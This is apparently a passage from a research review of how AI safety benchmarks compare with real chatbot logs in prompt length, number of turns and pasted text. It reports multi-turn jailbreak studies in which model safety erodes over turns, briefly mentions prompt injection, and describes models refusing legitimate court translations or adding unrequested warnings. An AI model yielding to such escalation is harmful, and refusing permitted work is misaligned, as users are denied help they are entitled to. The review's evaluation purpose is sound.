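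Later benchmarks build on the same items. Golchin and Wetter list StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench among those that draw on AdvBench or HarmBench. They found over 5,700 papers citing AdvBench, HarmBench and four of their main derivatives. A preference for single-sentence requests in 2023 can therefore affect many results that do not mention AdvBench.

The length of benchmark items can affect safety filters too. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* trained a small classifier on 400 AdvBench requests and tested it on the other 120. The harmless examples came from asking ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts". These averaged 14.67 tokens and, like the harmful ones, ranged from 8 to 33. The training data therefore contained no long harmless message and no harmful sentence inside one.

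Benchmark items can also be long. WildBench, a test of general ability, takes its tasks from WildChat conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that WildBench prompts average 499 tokens, against 92 for MT-Bench, an older test of general ability with 80 prompts. The average in WildChat's first release was 296 tokens, so the selection of tasks for WildBench may have favoured long prompts.

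A set built from real messages can also leave out the long ones. Meiklejohn and colleagues started from three million Reddit posts in which people discussed privacy, safety or security. They required at least ten questions per topic in each of three length bands: under 333 characters, 333 to 665, and 666 to 999. They excluded longer posts because the source data contained few of them.

The exclusion is reasonable for a test of ordinary questions, but a similar limit would matter more for a chat log. Under the lognormal model from the previous section, about 20 per cent of prompts in the first WildChat release have more than 250 tokens (roughly 1,000 characters), and these prompts contain about 84 per cent of all the text.

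HelpBench's questions also differ from the forum posts they came from. A language model rephrased every post to protect the writer's privacy, and researchers then removed greetings and added details that were obvious on the original forum, such as the name of the service. They kept only questions that a model could answer in a single reply.

### Items and log prompts side by side

The next table gives lengths in tokens for the main benchmark sets and chat logs. The figures for Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, AILuminate, GretelAI, WildGuardMix and the *PromptPrint* sample are conversions at four characters per token. The medians for LMSYS-Chat-1M and the first WildChat release are estimates from the lognormal model. Tokenizers differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

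| Prompts | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench behaviours | not published | 16 |
| HarmBench text items, without passages | 17 | 18 |
| Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, AILuminate | 14 to 34 | not published |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | 126 | 142 |
| GretelAI, WildGuardMix | over 175 | not published |
| ThoughtTrace | 13 | not published |
| WildChat, equal weight per user (*PromptPrint*) | 25 | 47 |
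| LMSYS-Chat-1M | about 31 | 70 |
| WildChat, first release | about 53 | 296 |

The medians partly support the idea that ordinary prompts are as short as benchmark items. The median ThoughtTrace prompt is slightly shorter than the average AdvBench request. Even in the first WildChat release, the typical prompt is only about three times as long as the typical HarmBench item, though the mean is more than 16 times as long. On this view, short items represent everyday prompts well enough but miss very long prompts and the conversation before a prompt.

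But the long tail explains only part of the gap. AdvBench items are all between 8 and 33 tokens long. The lognormal model puts only a little over a third of LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts in that range, and about a quarter of those in the first WildChat release. About 48 per cent of prompts in the first log and 60 per cent in the second are longer than the longest AdvBench item. Prompts of 60 tokens, nearly twice the AdvBench maximum, are ordinary in both logs.

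The result depends on the model, which fits only roughly, and on how much heavy users write. The same formula applied to the *PromptPrint* sample, which weights users equally, still puts about 39 per cent of prompts above 33 tokens.

The benchmarks also have a gap at the short end. By the model's estimate, about 15 per cent of prompts in each log are below 8 tokens. Many of these are presumably follow-ups such as "make it scarier". Self-contained harmful requests will rarely be this short, because they have to name the harm, which takes several words. Even a 16-token follow-up, which matches an AdvBench item in length, differs from it because the follow-up depends on earlier turns.

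### How long are the flagged prompts?

So far the comparison has been between harmful requests and prompts of every kind. Flagged prompts would be a better match for benchmark items, and the logs contain many of them. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two classifiers over the user prompts in the first release. Detoxify flagged 8.12 per cent and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05 per cent. At least one of the two flagged 10.46 per cent, but both flagged only 3.73 per cent. The researchers examined prompts that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so either tool alone misses many toxic prompts.

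The moderation tool flagged 6.05 per cent of the release's approximately 2.64 million user prompts. That is roughly 160,000 prompts, more than 300 times the size of AdvBench. Sexual content accounts for 88.51 per cent of the flagged prompts, but benchmarks treat it as a minor subject. In HarmBench, for example, "graphic and age-restricted content" is one topic within one of seven categories. Without the sexual prompts, about 18,000 flagged prompts remain, or 0.7 per cent of all user prompts.

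The tool's flags are also an imperfect measure of harmful requests. The tool scores what a text contains, so it can flag a harmless request to translate a violent scene and may miss a polite request for help with a fraud.

These rates are reported without prompt lengths, so the evidence on how long flagged prompts are is indirect. Zhao and colleagues identified the seven most prominent jailbreaks that WildChat users copied from the internet. Together these appear 9,845 times. The most frequent, Narotica, appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. Such jailbreaks tend to be several paragraphs long because they give the chatbot a character and a set of rules. But even if the tool flagged every copy, these seven would make up only about 6 per cent of the flagged prompts.

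In a sample of English WildChat conversations, 61.9 per cent of opening prompts ask for help with writing, including creative writing. If most sexual prompts are requests for stories, a typical one may be about 150 tokens long, or nine times the AdvBench average, based on the 114-word median for story requests in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*. That estimate is on the high side because the study set a 20-word minimum. Follow-ups in the same conversations may be very short, since a user can ask for more of the story in one word.

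A researcher with access to LMSYS-Chat-1M could easily find the true lengths by using its moderation labels to identify flagged user prompts and counting their tokens. The results would be most useful if they separated opening prompts from follow-ups, and sexual content from everything else. Otherwise, the median could mostly reflect how people write and continue erotic stories, and would be a poor guide to the length of a request for malware.

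## How many turns do real conversations and safety tests have?

An AdvBench or HarmBench item is normally the only prompt in its conversation. Most conversations in the public logs also have only one turn. Zhao and colleagues report that about 41 per cent of conversations in the first WildChat release have more than one turn, and 3.7 per cent have more than ten. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that 334,319 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M have more than one turn.

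Counting replies instead of conversations gives a different result. Suppose two people each ask a chatbot one question, while a third stays for eight turns. Two of the three conversations have a single turn, but seven of the ten replies follow earlier turns in the same conversation.

Every conversation has exactly one opening prompt, so

share of replies that answer an opening prompt = 1 / mean number of turns

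Conversations in the first WildChat release average 2.54 turns, so 39 per cent of replies (1 / 2.54) answer the opening message and the other 61 per cent follow at least one earlier turn. The next table applies the same formula to the other logs, using averages from Yan and colleagues and, for ThoughtTrace, totals from Jin and colleagues.

| Log | Mean turns | Median turns | Replies to an opening prompt |
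|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 2.54 | 1 | 39% |
| WildChat, later public release | 1.61 | 1 | 62% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.02 | 1 | 50% |
| ThoughtTrace | 3.96 | 4 | 25% |
| ShareChat, all products | 4.62 | 2 | 22% |
| ShareChat: ChatGPT | 5.28 | 2 | 19% |
| ShareChat: Perplexity | 1.41 | 1 | 71% |
| ShareChat: Grok | 3.69 | 1 | 27% |
| ShareChat: Gemini | 4.92 | 1 | 20% |
| ShareChat: Claude | 4.49 | 2 | 22% |

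One-turn conversations make up about 59 per cent of the first WildChat release but contain only 23 per cent of its replies. The remaining conversations average 4.8 turns. Conversations with at least 11 turns make up 3.7 per cent of the release and contain at least 16 per cent of its replies.

A test of opening prompts is relevant to every conversation, because every conversation has a first reply. But as a measure of how often a chatbot gives harmful replies, it covers at most 39 per cent of the replies in this release and 22 per cent of those in ShareChat.

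The later WildChat release averages fewer turns per conversation than the first, probably in part because 39 per cent of its conversations are templated. If each of those had a single turn, the rest would average 2.0, which is much closer to the first release's average.

The number of turns also depends on the website. Zheng and colleagues list a separate set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations that averages 1.2 turns, compared with 2.0 for LMSYS-Chat-1M. Arena visitors compare answers from two models, and one question is often enough for that. Perplexity's average is probably low for a similar reason, since people often stop searching once they get a good answer.

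ShareChat may overstate how long ordinary conversations last, because a long exchange is probably more interesting to share than a quick question. Its mean length is also more than twice its median, because a few conversations have hundreds of turns.

### Turns and messages

Jin and colleagues report a median of 8 turns per conversation for ThoughtTrace and 2 for both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They count each message as a turn, so these medians equal 4 and 1 prompt-and-reply pairs.

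Other figures for ThoughtTrace confirm the conversion. It has 17,058 messages in 2,155 conversations, or 3.96 message pairs per conversation. Opening requests are 25.2 per cent of user prompts, which implies 3.97 prompts per conversation.

*Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (Deng, Zhao and Huang, 2023) has the same problem. It covers conversations that ChatGPT users had published through a browser extension called ShareGPT. It reports a mean of 16.48 turns and a median of 6, but counts a question and its answer as two turns. Halving these figures gives a mean of 8.2 and a median of 3.

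Zhao and colleagues give a mean of only 3.51 for ShareGPT, so halving does not remove the whole discrepancy. The two papers report similar numbers of conversations (87,957 and 94,145), but one reports more than twice as many prompts, probably because they used copies of the dataset that kept different amounts of each conversation.

A high turn count doesn't always mean a long task. Some ShareGPT conversations have more than 700 messages, and Deng and colleagues suspect that the users didn't open a new chat when they changed the subject.

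### What people ask for in later turns

Most follow-ups in ThoughtTrace continue the earlier task. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each user prompt with the user's previous one. It classified 57.0 per cent of all prompts as extending the earlier task, 12.5 per cent as completely new requests, and 5.2 per cent as retries or variations. Nearly all the rest were opening requests. Among follow-ups, about 76 per cent extend the task, 17 per cent are new requests and 7 per cent are retries or variations.

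These labels are approximate, because GPT-5.4 received the two prompts without the chatbot's reply between them. A message such as "the second one" is hard to classify without knowing what the chatbot offered.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined follow-up messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M for reactions to the model's answers. One of the researchers read 300 multi-turn conversations, of which 223 remained after removing offensive and non-English ones. These contained 101 pieces of explicit feedback. Users repeated or rephrased a request in 37 cases, told the model it was wrong in 31, and asked for clarification in 24. The remaining 9 were positive.

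Multi-turn conversations in this log average about four turns, so the 223 conversations should have roughly 680 follow-ups. Rephrasings and corrections would then be about 10 per cent of follow-ups, compared with about 4 per cent for retries in ThoughtTrace. The categories don't match exactly, but a decline over time would make sense, since the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations date from 2023 and mostly involve a much weaker model. Neither study is good evidence about harmful follow-ups, because ThoughtTrace's paid participants had little reason to send any, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed offensive conversations before counting.

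Whether a follow-up is harmful can depend entirely on the earlier conversation. "Make it scarier" is an ordinary request after a ghost story for children, but after Pryce's letter to his landlord it is a request to strengthen a threat. A safety filter that processes only the latest message has to classify both the same way. It could also wrongly flag "He has to be dead by Friday", which looks alarming alone but could be a note about the plot of a crime novel.

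Some follow-ups, particularly completely new requests, can be understood without the earlier turns. If WildChat's follow-ups had the same mix as ThoughtTrace's, about 51 per cent of all replies in the first release would answer a prompt that extends, retries or varies an earlier one. That estimate may be somewhat high, because ThoughtTrace's format encouraged people to stay with one task.

### Safety tests with several turns

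Researchers have built many multi-turn safety tests, and models wrote much of the material. *MultiBreak* (2026), which introduces a new one, describes the earlier tests as either small extensions of single-turn sets or synthetic dialogues with limited coverage. This criticism favors the paper's own benchmark, but several of the earlier tests do fit the description.

*SafeMT* (2025), for example, generates dialogues of different lengths from harmful requests accompanied by images, and contains 10,000 samples. *Defensive M2S* (2026) lists two more sets: SafeDialBench, which has 4,053 dialogues, and CoSafe, which tests whether models notice harm when a message refers back to something said earlier. Models' failure rates on CoSafe range from 14 to 56 per cent.

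The dialogues in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) most closely resemble the "make it scarier" problem. One model is given a photograph and proposes harmful intentions that would fit the scene. Another writes a three-turn dialogue in a safe and an unsafe version, and people check the results. The researchers discard any dialogue with a turn that is unsafe by itself, so a model being tested has to use the context to recognise the danger. They also convert the dialogues to text by replacing the images with descriptions.

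This rule makes the benchmark a good test of context, but it excludes another common case, in which a real user may spend five turns on a harmless subject and then ask for something openly dangerous.

*CompanionSafe* (2026) tests chatbots that act as companions. A model plays the user throughout, with a personality, a scenario and instructions to pressure the chatbot in a particular area of safety. The chatbot sees only its own character description and the conversation. The researchers generate all 1,300 dialogues separately at one, three, five and seven turns.

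Zheng and colleagues built a small test from 50 real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, choosing five prominent jailbreak attempts against each of ten models. They then submitted these to other models. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 16 per cent of the replies from Llama-2-13B-chat and 74 per cent of those from Alpaca-13B, a model without safety training. Because the researchers picked strong attacks, these failure rates are useful for comparing models but far too high as estimates of failures in ordinary chat.

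Three to seven turns is a reasonable length for multi-turn safety tests, because conversations that continue past the first turn average 4.8 turns in the first WildChat release and about 4.1 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The tests differ from real conversations more in the user's goal than in length. Simulated users usually have instructions to get the model to misbehave, while most ThoughtTrace participants were continuing an everyday task.

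### Safety from one turn to the next

*TAF-MED* (2026) measures how often models give unsafe medical guidance to people who say they intend to treat themselves. Its results cover 4,000 three-turn conversations. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4 per cent at the first turn, 63.0 per cent at the second and 53.1 per cent at the third. Every model did worse at the second turn than at the first.

Of the conversations, 71.6 per cent contained at least one unsafe reply. A test limited to the first turn would have missed 63 per cent of these. Among the 2,915 conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4 per cent later became unsafe, usually at the next turn.

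A safe first reply did not reliably predict whether a model would stay safe in later turns. One model gave unsafe guidance at the first turn less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8 per cent against 33.8 per cent). But when its first reply was safe, it later failed in 96.2 per cent of conversations, compared with 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. Ranking the two models by their first replies would therefore put them in the wrong order for anyone worried about persistent users.

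Some of the rise from 26.4 to 71.6 per cent would occur even if earlier turns had no effect on the model. A longer conversation contains more replies, and each is another chance to fail. If every reply fails independently with probability p, then

share of conversations with at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

where K is the number of turns. With p at 26.4 per cent, 60 per cent of three-turn conversations would contain a failure. The rates at each turn are therefore better evidence that the conversation itself matters, and in *TAF-MED* they more than doubled from the first turn to the second.

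The same arithmetic affects *CompanionSafe*, where a judge marks a whole dialogue as unsafe if any reply in it is unsafe. A chatbot with a constant 5 per cent failure rate per reply would fail in 5 per cent of one-turn dialogues and 30 per cent of seven-turn ones. The judge also records which replies are unsafe, so a separate failure rate could be calculated for each turn, which would show much more clearly whether the chatbot becomes less careful as a dialogue goes on.

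*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) measures the safety of individual replies in branching conversations with a simulated user. The share of safe replies falls from nearly 100 per cent at the start to roughly 45 per cent at depth 11. For one starting prompt, the share for the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 46 per cent at depth 11 to 28 per cent in longer conversations, which extended as far as depth 101.

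The messages at depths 1, 11 and 101 are all model replies, which suggests that the numbering counts messages from both sides. If so, depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first. Most conversations in the logs have fewer than six turns, although someone who uses a chatbot for company or for a long piece of writing could easily have more.

During these conversations, the simulated user's messages became safer while the model's replies became less safe. The paper takes this as evidence that the model responds to the history as well as the latest message. That seems right, but it could happen in at least two ways. The model may be continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers, or the later messages may only look safe because a classifier given just "go on" or "and then?" has no harmful content to detect. In that case, the user is still asking for the same harmful thing in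 fewer words.

An average across turns can hide how a conversation develops. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) studies whether chatbots flatter users, escalate conversations and reinforce delusions. Some conversations had nearly the same overall level of a behaviour but very different patterns from turn to turn. A chatbot that starts badly and corrects itself can get the same average as one that starts well and gets steadily worse, but the second is more worrying for someone who keeps talking to it.

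### More turns, more text or more pressure?

*SafeMT* tested 17 models and found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns rose. This doesn't show that the number of turns is the cause. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models to stay safe in long dialogues, points out that such declines in safety combine the effect of a longer dialogue with the effect of stronger attacks, as the simulated user adapts to the model's replies.

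*TAF-MED* provides some evidence that the content of each turn matters. The third prompt came after more turns and more text than the second, yet the rate of unsafe replies fell by about 10 percentage points. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn, 495 returned to a safe reply at the third. If only depth or length mattered, and more of either made models less safe, the rate should have kept rising.

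Turn count and total length are even harder to separate, because every turn adds a reply to the model's input. At ThoughtTrace's median lengths, the input grows from 13 tokens at the first turn to 1,161 at the third and 3,457 at the seventh. Comparing one-turn with seven-turn dialogues therefore also means comparing very short inputs with fairly long ones, and long inputs may cause failures by themselves.

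Researchers could test the effect of form directly by giving a model the same five-turn dialogue, word for word, once as five turns and once as a transcript inside a single prompt. They could also keep the number of turns fixed and lengthen the earlier replies with harmless text. *Defensive M2S* already compresses multi-turn conversations to train safety filters, so converting dialogues at scale is practical.

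Training can also reduce the decline over turns. *SaFeR-Steer* lowered a small model's attack success rate at every dialogue length in SafeMT and raised its score on SafeMT's overall safety index from 0.50 to 0.81. Results for one generation of models may therefore be poor predictors of results for the next.

### What developers report

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less effective in long conversations, according to the news report *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new test set of long conversations based on real situations, which the company selected because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimates that its latest models at the time "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations".

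How reassuring that is depends on whether the percentage counts conversations or replies. If it counts conversations, fewer than 5 per cent contained a failure. If it counts replies and failures were independent, up to 40 per cent of ten-turn conversations could contain at least one. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the 40 per cent figure.

OpenAI relies on specially built tests partly because the relevant conversations are rare. It estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company warns that error rates on its difficult test sets do not represent average traffic.

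OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sets of conversations about self-harm and violence in which a harmful intention may be clear from the whole conversation but typically not from any single message. These conversations follow the same principle as *MTMCS-Bench* and imitate real high-risk use. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these sets. GPT-6 Astra also did better than earlier models against automated attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns.

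The automated attackers test the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The results therefore reflect only the model's own behaviour, and users of those products have more protection.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests sent in a single message slightly worse than other recent Claude models did. In multi-turn tests, it performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. The single-turn results therefore don't show that the model became less safe in longer conversations.

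Mythos 5.1 also handled harmful requests better in both kinds of test when it had the system prompt, the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website. Anthropic reported the same for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the same chatbots when tested through an API and through their chat interfaces. Most public benchmarks use an API, so their multi-turn results may not match what people experience on a company's website, even when the conversations are realistic.

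OpenAI argues in a post about models that work for long periods that a test is most useful when it reflects the distribution and length of real use. To check OpenAI's chat tests against that standard, outsiders would need to know how many turns ChatGPT conversations usually have. The best public figure is ShareChat's average of 5.28 turns, which covers only conversations that people chose to share.

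## How much of a real prompt is pasted, and what does pasting change?

The public logs store each message as one piece of text and do not record which parts the user typed and which they pasted from elsewhere, such as an email, an article or code. The share of pasted text is therefore unknown. Researchers have to infer it from other features of the prompts, none of which is reliable alone.

WildChat probably contains a lot of pasted material, because its users had no other way to show the chatbot a document. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site accepted only text, with no file uploads or web access. Some users told the chatbot to fetch data from a web address, which it could not do. On a service that accepts attachments, the same document may never appear in the prompt, and OpenAI's replays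 of real conversations exclude attachments.

### Clues in the logs

The simplest sign that a prompt contains pasted text is a jump in length. If someone has been sending messages of 13 tokens, the median in ThoughtTrace, and then sends one of 1,000, they probably did not type all of it, because typing that much English at 40 words a minute would take about 19 minutes. Prompts of that length probably contain most of the text in the first WildChat release, so pasted material could make up much of the log even if few prompts contain any.

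Length is a poor guide to what an individual prompt contains, though. A script can send a long template that nobody pasted, and a user can paste a one-line error message. A long prompt may also be a jailbreak copied from the internet, which is pasted but serves as the instruction, or the chatbot's own previous answer copied back into the conversation.

Code is easier to recognise than other pasted text, but the best-known figure for WildChat is based on the chatbot's replies, not on users' prompts. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, classed 18.4 per cent of conversations in the later public release as code-related because at least one reply contained a labelled code block. The figure therefore includes conversations in which someone types "write me a Python script that renames files" without pasting anything, and leaves out those in which someone pastes a broken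 function and gets an explanation in plain English.

Zhao and colleagues put the coding share much lower, at 6.7 per cent of 1,000 sampled prompts from the first release. The two figures come from different releases and use different definitions, and neither measures the share of prompts that contain pasted code. Counting code blocks in the prompts would give a closer estimate, but it would miss code pasted without formatting.

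The user's task is another clue to pasting, since requests to edit, translate or summarise usually come with a text. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to label 5,000 English WildChat conversations by task, one per IP address. Text editing was the fourth most common task, after explanation, information retrieval and code generation. Of the labels the researchers checked, 89 per cent were correct.

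Inferring from the task whether a prompt contains pasted text adds more errors. A request to summarise *Hamlet* needs no pasted text, and a request to edit may refer to the chatbot's previous answer, while a request for an explanation can come with three pages of a contract. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried a label closer to pasting, "quoted emails and messages", but dropped it because fewer than 70 per cent of the cases they checked were correct.

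A detector flagged personal information in 48 per cent of translation requests and 16 per cent of code-editing requests. This suggests that many of the texts in these requests were real letters and documents, although the detector made mistakes and could not distinguish fictional names from real ones.

A change of style within a message is probably the most direct clue that part of it was pasted. Pryce's message moves from lower-case typing to a formal letter and back again. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) looked for a similar pattern in the English opening messages of WildChat-4.8M and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Their program searched for a long block resembling a document or code, followed by a short passage of ordinary language. It found 64,229 different messages, and a language model classified 20,348 of them as containing such a block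 followed by a request from the user.

Two people checked a random 100 of the 20,348 and agreed that 89 were genuine matches. That implies about 18,110 genuine matches in the whole pool, or 16,557 at the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval.

The result shows that people write such messages, but not how common they are. The search ignored follow-ups and messages that end with the pasted text, and the two annotators saw only messages that had passed the screen. They also could not confirm that anyone had pasted text, because someone who writes a formal paragraph and then adds a casual remark produces the same pattern.

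### The SEAM experiment

Panthi and colleagues also built SEAM, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell where pasted text ends and the user's own words resume. It consists of 300 editing tasks, 50 from each of six public sources. Two contain code, and the others contain single sentences, long prose, scientific paragraphs and technical forum posts. Each task has an instruction, a text to edit and, in most versions, a short comment typed after the text. The comments, such as "I barely slept last night", contain no request and should not appear in the edited text.

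The model receives each task in six versions:

- with no comment, as a baseline
- with the comment on the line directly after the text
- with a blank line between the text and the comment
- with markers around the text and the comment outside them
- with the same markers and an instruction to leave out anything outside them
- with a comment that suits the text, such as a programmer's note after code, on the next line

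"Absorption" in this study means that the comment's meaning turns up in the edited text. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote a forum post to include the words "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified". Mentioning the comment separately, such as by telling the user that it was left out, does not count. The scoring program searches for the comment's distinctive words and then, if the text is prose, for sentences that imply the same thing. It counts only matches that are absent from the baseline output.

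All 20 models absorbed some comments. When the comment was on the next line, absorption rates ranged from 7.7 to 66.7 per cent. The table gives percentages for the models with the lowest and highest rates and for the three most advanced models in the study.

| Model | Next line | Blank line | Markers | Markers and instruction | Comment that suits the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
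| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | 32.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7 | 72.3 | 35.3 | 0.3 | 60.0 |

A blank line, which most people would use to separate a comment from a letter, did not significantly reduce absorption in any of the 20 models and significantly increased it in three. Markers significantly reduced absorption in all but Llama-3.1-8B, which already had the lowest rate.

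The added instruction lowered the rates further, but with it, 16 of the 50 Python programs that Claude Opus 4.8 returned had invalid syntax, compared with none in the baseline. In eight of those 16, the only problem was that the model had copied the marker lines into the program.

Absorption depended heavily on the type of text. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, absorbed 86 to 98 per cent of casual comments when editing single sentences, but at most 2 per cent when editing code. When the comment looked like a programmer's note, Claude Opus 4.8's rate on code rose from 0 to 81 per cent. Across all the tasks, comments that suited the text significantly increased absorption in 17 models.

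The models therefore seem to rely partly on whether a sentence fits the text before it. This is reasonable, and some of these cases are hardly errors. For example, a human editor who found the comment "# TODO: benchmark the serialization bottleneck in staging" directly below a program would probably also treat it as part of the program.

SEAM's percentages do not predict how often absorption happens in real chats, because every source has equal weight and only 24 casual comments rotate through the 300 tasks. SEAM also puts the request first and ends with a remark that asks for nothing, whereas in most of the log messages that both annotators accepted, the pasted text came first and the user's request followed. A request at the end might be easier to recognise as the user's own words.

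More importantly for safety testing, SEAM measures a benign error, since the comments are harmless and the usual result would be an odd sentence in somebody's email. The same confusion could matter more in a message like Pryce's, where the clearest sign of bad intent is the closing remark about wanting the landlord nervous. To use that remark as evidence of what Pryce wants, a model has to attribute it to him and not to the letter, and no SEAM task tests this.

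A third party can also plant instructions for the model in pasted text, an attack known as prompt injection. Other benchmarks cover this attack, and SEAM does not include an attacker.

### Marking pasted text

A chat interface can detect a paste, so it could pass that information to the model. According to Panthi and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, began doing this in September 2026. Its chat box in the VS Code editor marks any paste of more than 800 characters or two line breaks so that the model can distinguish it from typed text.

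The threshold would leave 100 of the 300 SEAM texts unmarked, including all 50 single-sentence edits, where absorption was most common. Pryce's letter would also go unmarked if he pasted it as it appears in the first section, because it is a single paragraph of about 640 characters. A lower threshold would mark more of these texts, but it would also mark every pasted name and web address.

Other messages have no boundary to detect. If Pryce writes his instruction, the letter and the closing remark in a notes app and then pastes all three together, the interface records one paste. Dictated messages and API requests have no paste record.

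Marking would also help researchers, because a company that kept the marks in its logs could measure how much of its traffic was pasted, at least for pastes above the threshold, instead of guessing from style or length.

### When the harm is in the pasted text

Harmful content can enter through the pasted text even when the instruction is harmless. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,357 harmful texts written by an uncensored language model, averaging about 311 tokens each. The researchers combined every text with each of nine ordinary tasks and gave the resulting prompts to nine models. OpenAI's moderation classifier then judged whether each reply was harmful.

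Models gave harmful replies most often on tasks that stay close to the supplied text. Averaged over the models, the rate was 51 per cent for translation, 40 per cent for summaries and 32 per cent for polishing, which is roughly the task Pryce asks for. It was 7 per cent when the model only had to write something new on the same topic. Over all nine tasks, the rate ranged across models from 4 per cent for Llama 3 to 45 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5.2 had a higher rate, at 36 per cent, than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, at 22 per cent.

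The models could often detect hateful text when told to check for it. In a smaller test with 94 hateful texts and six of the older models, Chu and colleagues added an instruction to check the text for safety before translating it. Five of the models then produced harmful translations less than 5 per cent of the time. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate fell by 72 percentage points, to 28 per cent.

Most real documents are not harmful from beginning to end. Four of six models were more likely to translate a hateful passage when it was a small part of a mostly harmless text. Several safety filters also missed passages in mixed text that they had caught in isolation, although OpenAI's moderation classifier missed few. Checking the text in smaller pieces caught many of the missed passages. Lengthening the input by repeating the same passage had little effect on most models, so mixing in harmless text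 seems to matter more than length.

A test of short, openly harmful requests would miss these failures. HarmBench's contextual items would also miss them, because the harm in those items is in the request.

However, the failure rates depend on a contested standard. Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when it finds harmful material, as a professional translators' code of ethics requires for texts that could harm the public interest. By that standard, an accurate translation of a violent text counts as a failure, even though a moderator, a historian or the victim of a threat may have a good reason to ask for it.

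### Refusing legitimate work

In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a test based on the work of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use language models to draft translations and summaries. They took 100 passages from public rulings, mostly about sexual offences, and turned them into 5,200 requests in four languages. Every request is legitimate, so any refusal is an error.

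Of the five open models tested, Llama 3.3 refused about 7 per cent of requests, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused 7 per cent of translations and 15 per cent of summaries. The other three almost never refused, but one of them, Gemma 4, added a warning or comment to 27 per cent of its translations. A refusal rate would not count these additions, which are a problem in a legal document.

Both models that refused did so more often when the instruction and the ruling were in the same language. A change of language may help a model separate the instruction from the document, much as markers did in SEAM, but differences in safety training between languages could also contribute. Context about the user also reduced refusals. In a smaller test, a one-sentence system prompt identifying the court halved Llama 3.3's refusals.

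OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, is closer to the court's view than to the translators' code. According to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it lets models transform restricted content that a user supplies, including hazardous information, but not sexual content involving minors. GPT-5.2's high rate in the study by Chu and colleagues may therefore partly reflect deliberate policy. The exception for minors might also help explain GPT-OSS's refusals, since many of the court's passages concern child abuse.

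Models can refuse harmless questions far more often when the user asks about supplied text. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) studied systems that search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the user's prompt. The user does not paste anything, but the model receives a similar mixture of question and supplied text. When some or all of the passages were harmful, models sometimes refused harmless questions, such as how to design a secure application. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 per cent of all the harmless questions, including those with only harmless passages, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 per cent.

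Llama models were more cautious than Qwen models in all three studies. In the test by Chu and colleagues, Llama 3 produced the fewest harmful replies and Qwen3 nearly the most, including for 96 per cent of translations. In the court test, Llama 3.3 refused some legitimate requests and Qwen3 refused none. The comparison is loose because the studies used different versions and sizes, but it suggests that some models score well on missed harm because they refuse more. A test of supplied text should therefore measure both missed harm and refusals of legitimate requests on the same models.

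*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that adding even one document, nearly always a safe one, could significantly change how models responded to harmful questions. Adding more documents made the models more likely to answer. The models were older, but the finding is a reason to doubt that refusal rates on bare requests hold when an article is pasted underneath.

Refusals are also harder to count when a prompt includes a document. In an example from *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a model with no documents refused to answer a harmful question on safety grounds. When given irrelevant documents about gardening, it replied that they contained no information on the question's topic. Both replies are safe, but the second does not show that the model would have refused if the documents had contained the answer.

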